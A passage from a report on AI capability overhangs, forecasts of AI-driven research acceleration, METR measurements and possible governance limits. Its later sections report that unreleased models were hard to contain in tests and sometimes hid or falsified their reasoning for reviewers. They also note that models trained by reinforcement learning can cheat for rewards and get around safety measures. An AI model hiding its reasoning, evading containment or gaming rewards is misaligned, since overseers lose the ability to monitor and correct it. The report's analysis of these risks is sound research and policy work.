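times today's. Other values of ρ give very different results:

| ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 5 times | 6 times |
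| −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0 | 32 times | No limit |

Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit the speed-up to between twofold and a hundredfold. Davidson expects AI research to lie between −0.2 and 0. The economists studied what happens when a factory hires more workers, but AI researchers could also become cleverer and think faster. More efficient algorithms also let a company run more experiments of a given kind on the same chips. Over the past ten years, algorithms kept improving even though the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so that researchers could run fewer experiments close to that size.

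Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken the last two arguments. If the most valuable improvements help only at large scale, many small experiments could miss them. The steady improvement of the past decade may also have depended on the growing size of training runs. Davidson left plenty of room for such problems, estimating a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute for training could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

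In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power in AI research. They studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond to such a change by using far more computing power per employee, each input can probably replace the other.

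The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power depended on how computing power was measured. Using raw computing power, the estimate was 2.58. Any value above 1 means that labour can replace computing power well enough to avoid a ceiling. Using the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, the estimate was about zero. In that case, a million extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra chips.

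The study has only 27 observations, too few to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that each company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. Epoch found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments, which suggests that this ratio was wrong, at least for that year. A constant error would have little effect on the results, but both could be wrong if the ratio changed over time.

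### How the 2026 estimates compare

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) takes the possibility of an explosion seriously. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The paper cites central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else held research back, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But the paper calls the evidence on computing power mixed. If useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that an explosion on a fixed stock of chips is impossible.

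Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that a single *r* combines two kinds of progress that can't replace each other. Better efficiency lets the same chips do more of the work AI can already do, but the tasks that only people can do then delay everything else. Greater capability lets AI take over more of those tasks, but without better efficiency, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks. An explosion therefore needs both to improve fast enough.

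On Tadepalli's central figures, efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold, so

$$r_{\text{efficiency}} = \frac{\ln 2.51}{\ln 2.36} \approx 1.07$$

with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. The matching figure for capability was 3.45, which makes efficiency the likelier obstacle. Both figures exceeded 1 in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, and the model also leaves out the computing power that experiments and training need. Including it could only make an explosion harder to sustain.

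Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the feedback is already strong enough. They measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. On their figures, raising the index by one point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency, which takes about 15% more research. Each new point therefore has to make research at least 15% more productive to supply the extra research needed for the next one.

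Anthropic's models gained 16 points in a little over a year, and its engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

$$4^{1/16} - 1 \approx 9\%$$

per point. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure too high, so the true value is probably lower still. They also think that it is rising. This is compatible with METR's later finding that AI had probably begun to speed up research at Anthropic, because AI can make research faster without making it accelerate on its own.

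An acceleration could also begin and then stall. Suppose half of a system's computing power goes to a process that AI researchers can optimize and half to one that they can't. Even if they reduce the computing power needed for the first process to zero, the system becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, especially where researchers can check an improvement easily.

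The 2026 estimates of *r* fall in the lower part of Eth and Davidson's range, and the objection about computing power remains unanswered. Both points make an explosion that runs for many doublings less likely than the 2025 report suggested, but they are weaker evidence against a short burst. If the first doubling took a month, even an *r* slightly below 1 would give a company 30 times as much AI labour within half a year, provided it had enough computing power for its experiments.

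### The falling cost of a given score

The surplus can grow quickly even if AI never speeds up its own development, because the same performance keeps getting cheaper. Eth and Davidson cite an informal analysis in which the cost of running a language model of a given ability had halved about every 3.6 months since November 2021, or fallen roughly tenfold each year. At that rate, an answer that costs 30 cents today would cost 0.3 cents in two years.

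In the worked example at the start, a budget had to wait eleven years for cheaper chips to multiply the number of copies it could pay for by 40. If costs fall tenfold a year, the same gain takes

$$\frac{\log 40}{\log 10} \approx 1.6 \text{ years}$$

So even if hardware is the last ingredient to arrive and the first system uses all the hardware its builder can afford, there could be a large hardware surplus about 19 months later.

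Prices fall partly because software improves, but also because chips improve and competition can force companies to accept smaller profits. Tadepalli cites an estimate that removes the effect of better hardware, using the prices of models that anyone can download. It implies that software alone makes reaching a given score on a science test about 3.2 times cheaper each year. At that rate, a 40-fold gain takes a little over three years.

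The cost of reaching a given test score may also fall faster than the cost of doing the work the test is meant to measure. Developers can train a small model to do well on familiar kinds of questions, but it may still fail at a long project that the original, more expensive model could finish. The price of a completed project would therefore be a better guide to the overhang than the price of an answer.

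The first system able to do a job may also cost more than the person doing it now. If it costs ten times as much, its cost will fall to the person's pay after about two years at the slower rate, or one year at the faster one. Until then, employers would have little reason to run many copies, even if they could rent plenty of chips.

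## Which ingredient is in shortest supply in 2026

The size of an overhang depends on which ingredient comes last, so forecasters want to know what is holding AI back now. Developers lack chips, memory and electricity in 2026, but what slows them today may not be the last ingredient to arrive. A better test than looking at shortages is to ask how AI should be improving now if each view about the last ingredient is right.

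| If this comes last | What we should now observe | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Ability rises smoothly with computing power | Algorithms and data are improving steadily too |
| An idea | Some important ability stays flat however much developers spend | Developers haven't seriously tried to improve it |
| Data | Progress is fast where a computer can check the answers and slow elsewhere | Nobody has a method that learns well without such checks |
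| Integration | The same model does much better in a better system | The better system uses more computing power |

In November 2026, METR published several reports relevant to these predictions. They cover how long a task AI can complete, how well it does work that computers can't grade, and how quickly one company's models are improving.

### How METR measures a time horizon

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers pay skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and average the times of those who succeed. They then give the model the same tasks, several times each, and fit a curve to its success rate. In the notation of METR (2026), the curve is equivalent to

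$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. If *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 0.6, the model has an 80% chance only on tasks that take a person up to about 70 minutes.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. It also averages over uneven abilities. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

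Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Over a year, that is growth of

$$2^{12/3.6} \approx 10\text{-fold}$$

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

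The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in those times, however, could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, which would affect the doubling time.

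Doublings of AI's time horizon don't always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. Recent doublings fall in the harder range, so they represent more improvement than some earlier ones did.

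The hardware view predicts steady growth, but steady growth is weak evidence for it because developers were improving everything else at the same time. A forecast from early 2026 offers a stricter test. *METR Time Horizons* reported that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of computing budgets. Developers can shift computing power into a new kind of training only until it uses most of what they have. The doubling time in November still implied tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not yet appeared.

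### Why progress is getting harder to measure

None of the roughly 230 tasks in METR's earlier set was longer than 30 hours, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66.

With so few long tasks, small choices in the analysis affect the estimate. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about seven. It fell to nine hours when the researchers counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed, even though this raised the model's score. A few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve of success rate against task length, and removing them made the curve drop more steeply among the long tasks.

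Longer tasks are expensive to add. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, and the best models may have improved a great deal by the time that work is finished.

Cotra's forecasts show how hard the results are to interpret. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the end of the year was a time horizon of 24 hours. By March, after the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra thought that guess looked much too low. The 27 hours reported in November is close to the original guess, but METR measured it on harder tasks, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

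### Work that a computer can't grade

The difference in progress between kinds of work supports the data view fairly well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. All three measures depend heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers.

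The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed steady progress but no acceleration. This test gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. A computer can check those answers too, so checkability alone can't explain why this measure differs from the others. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't focused their training on working under such tight limits. WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

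METR has tried to test judgement directly. In one task, a model designs a new test of AI abilities and METR's staff assess it. They found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

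That improvement counts against a strict version of the idea view, in which judgement should not have improved. It doesn't show how fast judgement is improving, because a year's change in a rough human rating isn't much of a trend. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

People often develop good judgement from a few examples and without an automatic grader. The gap between the two kinds of work may therefore be due either to a shortage of graded examples, as the data view holds, or to the lack of an algorithm that could do without them.

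Integration could also explain part of the gap. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks set by its employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original set. The models may have lacked files or background knowledge that the employees had. But Starace found that a better scaffold helped some models much more than others, so better integration alone probably won't close the gap for every model.

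### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

A METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

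The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

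This is less visible in released models alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the results for public models could fit a single jump at the release of Anthropic's Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. The results for unreleased models make that reading much less plausible.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. METR tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

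If that is right, AI must be making researchers far more than twice as productive, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues. Take the earlier figures, in which effective compute grows twelvefold a year, fourfold from more computing power and threefold from better algorithms. Doubling the pace means growing 12², or 144-fold. Chips still supply only a factor of four, so algorithms have to supply 36. Compared with the usual threefold improvement, that is

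$$\frac{\log 36}{\log 3} \approx 3.3$$

times the normal pace. Cotra's own assumptions give 2.5 to 3.

If computing power for experiments matters as much as labour, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Cotra guesses that AI has raised research labour about tenfold, after allowing for uncertainty and for good ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a roughly twelvefold gain.

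These figures make the tightest hardware limits hard to believe. In Forethought's formula, a *ρ* of −1 limits the gain from extra labour to twofold. Davidson (2026) similarly concludes in *Updates from METR report* that the findings rule out strong versions of the compute bottleneck, but still thinks that chips could become the limit later, or that important algorithms might appear only at larger training scales. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

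METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment on the same question. The researchers randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The task was well defined, and because the experiment compared two AI models, it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI.

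The larger assessment is hard for outsiders to check. To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also acknowledged that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### What Anthropic's threshold means

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra, the July 2026 version applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

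In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

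Anthropic first told investors that it might soon meet the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met it, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. The announcement is therefore a forecast by people with access to unpublished data. It is some evidence that Anthropic expects no missing ingredient to stop its progress soon, but it doesn't independently confirm that progress has already doubled.

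### Continual learning

Perhaps the most cited missing idea is continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from its work after release. In June 2025, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued that its absence was a main reason companies struggled to use AI for more office work. Human employees are valuable largely because of what they learn over months on the job.

Patel compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. A beginner given only notes would not play well, however good the notes were.

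Patel expected a big jump in usefulness once someone solved this, because copies of a model could pool their experience. If 10,000 copies worked in different offices, they would gather 10,000 working days of experience each day, which would take one person about 40 years. Pooling would make surplus copies more valuable, but the size of the jump depends on how well the first version works. Developers might start with modest gains from retraining a model each week on its corrected work. Privacy rules could also limit the pooling.

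METR's time horizons test only part of this ability. METR designs its tasks for someone with little knowledge of the project, such as a new employee or a freelancer. In six months of full-time work, that employee would gain about 1,000 hours of experience. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow from 27 hours to 1,000 in

$$3.6 \times \log_2\left(\frac{1{,}000}{27}\right) \approx 19 \text{ months}$$

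A model with a 1,000-hour horizon might still begin every project as a newcomer. But long tasks require some learning along the way. Someone fixing a complicated program has to remember which repairs have failed. Longer horizons therefore suggest that models are getting better at learning within a task, even if they later forget what they learned.

The speed-up at Anthropic weakens the case that continual learning is holding everything back, because the models apparently helped to double the pace of progress despite whatever they lacked. However, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's unreleased models already have some form of continual learning. The poorer results on tasks set by OpenAI's employees fit Patel's argument better, because real work usually depends on knowledge of earlier work.

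Continual learning could therefore be the last missing ingredient for the wider economy but not for AI research. AI systems that do research might then help to find it. In 2025, Patel gave roughly even odds that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November 2026, Patel expected superintelligence by 2030.

### Whether anything essential is missing

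In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) come close to saying that nothing essential is missing. They work for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and infer from METR's estimates that AI is speeding up progress to about 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. They all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather use it with no human researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI.

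Their forecast extends recent trends and assumes that no new obstacle will stop those trends. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged that nobody knows what time horizon would amount to fully automated programming, or whether any finite one would. Mowshowitz accepts much of the same evidence but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%.

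Several prominent researchers have said that AI needs a new approach. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, argued in November 2025 that the field was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research. His main reason was that models generalise much worse than people. He guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was five to 20 years away.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in September 2025 that language models learn to imitate people instead of learning from the results of their own actions. He expects that a system that learns throughout its life will need a different design. Yann LeCun, who left Meta around the end of 2025 to start a company, favours "world models", which learn to predict what will happen in their surroundings.

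These criticisms concern how models learn, while METR mostly measures what they can do after training, so both could be right. A model that learns slowly can become very capable if its developers have millions of examples, but it will struggle where they have too few or can't check its answers. Sutskever and Sutton made their arguments before METR found that AI was probably accelerating research at Anthropic. Someone who agrees with them now has to explain why those gains will stop short of transformative AI, or accept that current models might help develop the systems that replace them.

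### Why the answer may be clear only afterwards

Suppose that in 2028 a company trains a model with ten times the usual computing power, a new method of continual learning, and a million tasks graded by experts. The model can do most office work, and commentators credit the new method. To find out whether they are right, the company would have to train the model three more times, leaving out a different one of these improvements each time. If all three versions failed, the original model needed all three improvements. Few companies would spend billions of dollars on models they expected to fail.

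One ingredient can also produce another. If a data centre opens and the 100,000 AI researchers running on it soon find the new method, the idea came last in one sense, but the chips made it possible.

Some observations would still shift the odds beforehand. If AI increased Anthropic's research labour another tenfold, Cotra's simple model implies that software progress would initially speed up by about another factor of three (the square root of ten). If the pace barely changed, computing power for experiments would look like the scarce input. It would also support the hardware view if time horizons started growing more slowly soon after chip deliveries slowed.

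A developer could test whether data or ideas are missing by paying experts to grade a very large number of research plans. If models trained on those grades learned to produce plans that worked in practice, then the missing ingredient was data. If they learned only to produce plans that graders liked, the missing ingredient would seem more likely to be a better learning method.

An evaluator could test continual learning by giving a model the same job for 100 days and comparing its work on the first and last days. If each new generation started at a higher level but none improved on the job, that would support the view that a new idea is missing. If the improvement over the 100 days grew steadily with each generation, that would suggest existing methods were enough. To test integration, the evaluator could give last year's model this year's tools and the same computing budget as the newest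 model. If the old model did almost as well as the newest, developers would have built up a capability overhang, meaning unused capability that better integration could release.

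## How much time policymakers and safety teams would have

Governments and safety teams have to prepare before anyone knows which ingredient will come last. Safety teams are the employees who test a company's models and try to keep them under control. They usually learn of a new result months before governments or the public do, so the table gives separate ranges for safety teams and governments. The ranges are judgements, and the assumption behind each one follows the table. Data and integration have two rows each because each has two forms that leave very different amounts of time.

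| What comes last | Earliest sign, and who can see it | Warning for the developer's safety team | Warning for governments and the public | Measures that could work in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chip orders and building plans, which anyone can follow | 6 months to 3 years | 3 months to 3 years | Limits on training runs, reports of chip purchases |
| An idea | A small trial that goes well, seen by a few researchers | 3 months to 2 years | 0 to 14 months | Outside evaluators in companies, emergency powers passed beforehand |
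| Data that people gather | Hiring of experts and purchases of tasks, partly visible outside | 1 to 5 years | 0 to 4 years | Tests and rules for each new kind of work |
| Data that models make | A new way to check answers, seen by one company | 4 to 7 months | Little or none | Outside evaluators in companies, tests during training |
| Technical integration | A big gain from a new scaffold, seen by whoever builds it | 0 to 3 months | Little or none | Safety buffers, the ability to withdraw a model quickly |
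| Adoption | AI spreading through workplaces, visible to everyone | 10 to 45 years | 10 to 45 years | Ordinary laws, retraining |

Every row except the last assumes the finished system has large effects as soon as it works. For hardware, the upper figure assumes the system needs a very large data centre that nobody has started to build. The lower figures assume the developer rents existing chips and trains for about 100 days. In that case, outsiders learn of the deal when training starts, and the safety team learns of it about three months earlier.

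For an idea, the lower figure assumes the developer goes straight from a successful small trial to a full training run of about 100 days. The upper figure is the longest Byrnes expects between the first impressive results and superintelligence. OpenAI had a prototype of its reasoning model about ten months before it released one. A similar delay would leave outsiders with between zero and 14 months. Christiano would expect both groups to have years, because weaker versions would come first and already matter.

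If people gather the data, the range is one to five years. The low end is a guess at how long it takes to write and test tasks for a new kind of work. The high end is the time from Li's early work on ImageNet in 2007 to AlexNet in 2012. The range also assumes that outsiders recognise the effort a year late. If models generate the data, that might take between a month and 100 days, and training on it another 100 days.

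A small team can often build a better scaffold in weeks, and three months is enough time for a complicated one. If a customer builds the scaffold, the safety team may get no warning. Adoption might take ten years, as Davidson guessed, or 45 years, as it did for electric motors in American factories. Those figures don't cover an AI company's use of its own models, which can begin at once.

### Models that only their developers see

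Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones, according to people familiar with the companies' internal debates. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen such sources, Mills (2026) writes that many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be safely released, and that the models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. The sources are anonymous and the article doesn't measure the gap, so outsiders can't tell how many months ahead the unreleased models are.

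The public has some evidence of what unreleased models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. A result like that gives an idea of the model's ability in one subject, but not of whether it can run a research project or evade its monitors.

Employees are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would stop customers from misusing them, but most outsiders rely on public releases to judge AI progress. Time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, so if a company held every model back for a year, the public would see only models with about a tenth of the time horizon of the company's best one. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements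 that could slow its releases.

Early access helps a safety team only if the team can find out what the model is capable of. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for reviewers. A team could have such a model for six months and discover a dangerous ability only on the last day.

Anthropic has proposed ways to narrow the gap between insiders and outsiders. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to bring in outside evaluators with access similar to that of its internal risk teams. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,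 wants legislation to include such evaluators. His principles also include a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic were an early trial of this kind of access. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but not most of the key evidence behind them. A government that wanted to act on those conclusions would have to trust METR's judgement or get the evidence itself.

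### How long institutions take

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply more than four years later, in August 2025. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that helps employers choose whom to hire, start on December 2, 2027 for one group of systems and August 2, 2028 for another, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those dates are more than six and a half years and more than seven years after the proposal. In the table, only slow adoption reliably leaves enough time to write a law like this after the first sign appears.

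The American framework is much faster but covers less. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that a June 2026 executive order called for companies to voluntarily give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is less than half the time METR spent at Anthropic. The period also depends on a release date, so it never begins if a company keeps a model for its own use.

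Governments can act within days when they already have the legal power. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which weren't designed for this purpose, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. If the last missing ingredient is an idea, a government may have time to use only the powers that its legislature granted years earlier.

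International agreements are harder. On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). If they meet that deadline, they will have a framework in late 2027, but most will still have to turn it into national law. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

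The United States has so far preferred promises from companies. In late September 2026, President Trump and six technology firms signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The White House was considering making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But within days Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*), so even a binding accord would leave out the other main AI power.

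Few institutions would be ready for a late breakthrough. As Sandberg noted in *Why early singularities are softer*, people have little incentive to maintain expensive protections against something that seems unlikely. This is less of a problem in 2026, when AI is visibly improving. The problem could return if progress stalled for ten years while chips kept getting cheaper. The hardware overhang would also be largest if a new idea arrived after such a stall.

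### Rules based on chips

A government can regulate AI hardware because advanced chips are hard to make and large data centres are hard to hide. Only one company makes the most advanced machines for printing circuit patterns onto chips, and three make most of the high-bandwidth memory. If hardware is the last missing ingredient, regulators would often have a year or more to cap the size of training runs or require developers to report large chip purchases. Even a rough cap could work, since a developer with too few chips can't finish the system.

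The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, partly takes this approach. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that such laws largely assume that larger-scale pretraining makes AI more capable. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as letting models reason for longer before they answer.

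Better algorithms also weaken any fixed compute threshold. If they become three times as efficient each year, a system that takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train today will take 10²⁵ in two years, and will then fall below the threshold. Regulators could cut the threshold to a third each year to keep up, but they would soon be supervising many small companies and universities.

A new method that needs little compute could stay below the EU's compute threshold from the start. Training Byrnes's brain-like system would take only about one 500th of that amount. Its developers would also need too few chips to appear in reports of large purchases.

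Limits on chips might still delay such a discovery. If much algorithmic progress depends on ever larger training runs, as Davidson thinks possible, a cap on the largest runs would slow that progress too. But finding a method that works on ten chips may not require large runs. To learn of such a method in time, a government would need information from people, for example through a legal duty to report striking research results and protection for employees who report them. These measures work only if the researchers belong to an organisation the government knows about.

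### Capability limits based on perplexity

OpenAI has proposed limiting how capable models become instead of how many chips developers use. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests basing the limits partly on how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other methods mainly harness it. Suppose the model gives a probability *p* to each of the *n* tokens that actually come next. Its loss and its perplexity are then

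$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

A lower loss means better predictions. On OpenAI's private code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). A loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.69 would mean 50%.

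Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

Regular publication of these losses would give outsiders more warning. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the later rate, a developer would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in

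$$\frac{0.76 - 0.70}{0.156} \approx 0.38 \text{ years}$$

or a little under five months, and to 0.68 in about six. At the earlier rate, the same improvements would take about 2.7 and 3.6 years. Outsiders who knew only the earlier trend would have expected about seven times as much warning as they would get if the later one continued.

A limit on loss would cover some improvements that a limit on chips misses, because using computing power more efficiently lowers the loss without adding chips. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee who, speaking personally, preferred perplexity to computing power for this reason. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from such efficiency gains.

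Developers can't yet compare their losses directly, though. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a line of code equally well, each with a total loss of 7. If one model splits the line into 10 tokens and the other into 14, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.50. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would fix this, but each company also tests on its own private code.

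Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own loss curve in reply. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, which takes place after pretraining. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

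| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores well below o3. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit on loss would have missed most of the company's progress in that time.

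In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov uses 19 reasoning models that anyone can download to estimate how much a cap on perplexity could slow progress. Among models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best scores overall rose by 13.3, so progress at fixed loss was 52% as fast (95% range 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave similarly, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress, and one year of warning would become about two. The gain would be smaller if companies moved money from pretraining to methods that the cap doesn't cover.

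Kaplan expects them to do that, and warns that relying more on reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path". Models trained this way can learn to cheat for higher rewards, including by getting around safety measures. Developers could also manipulate a model's perplexity. In Ivanov's example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity because it assigns some correct tokens zero probability, yet it could be extremely capable.

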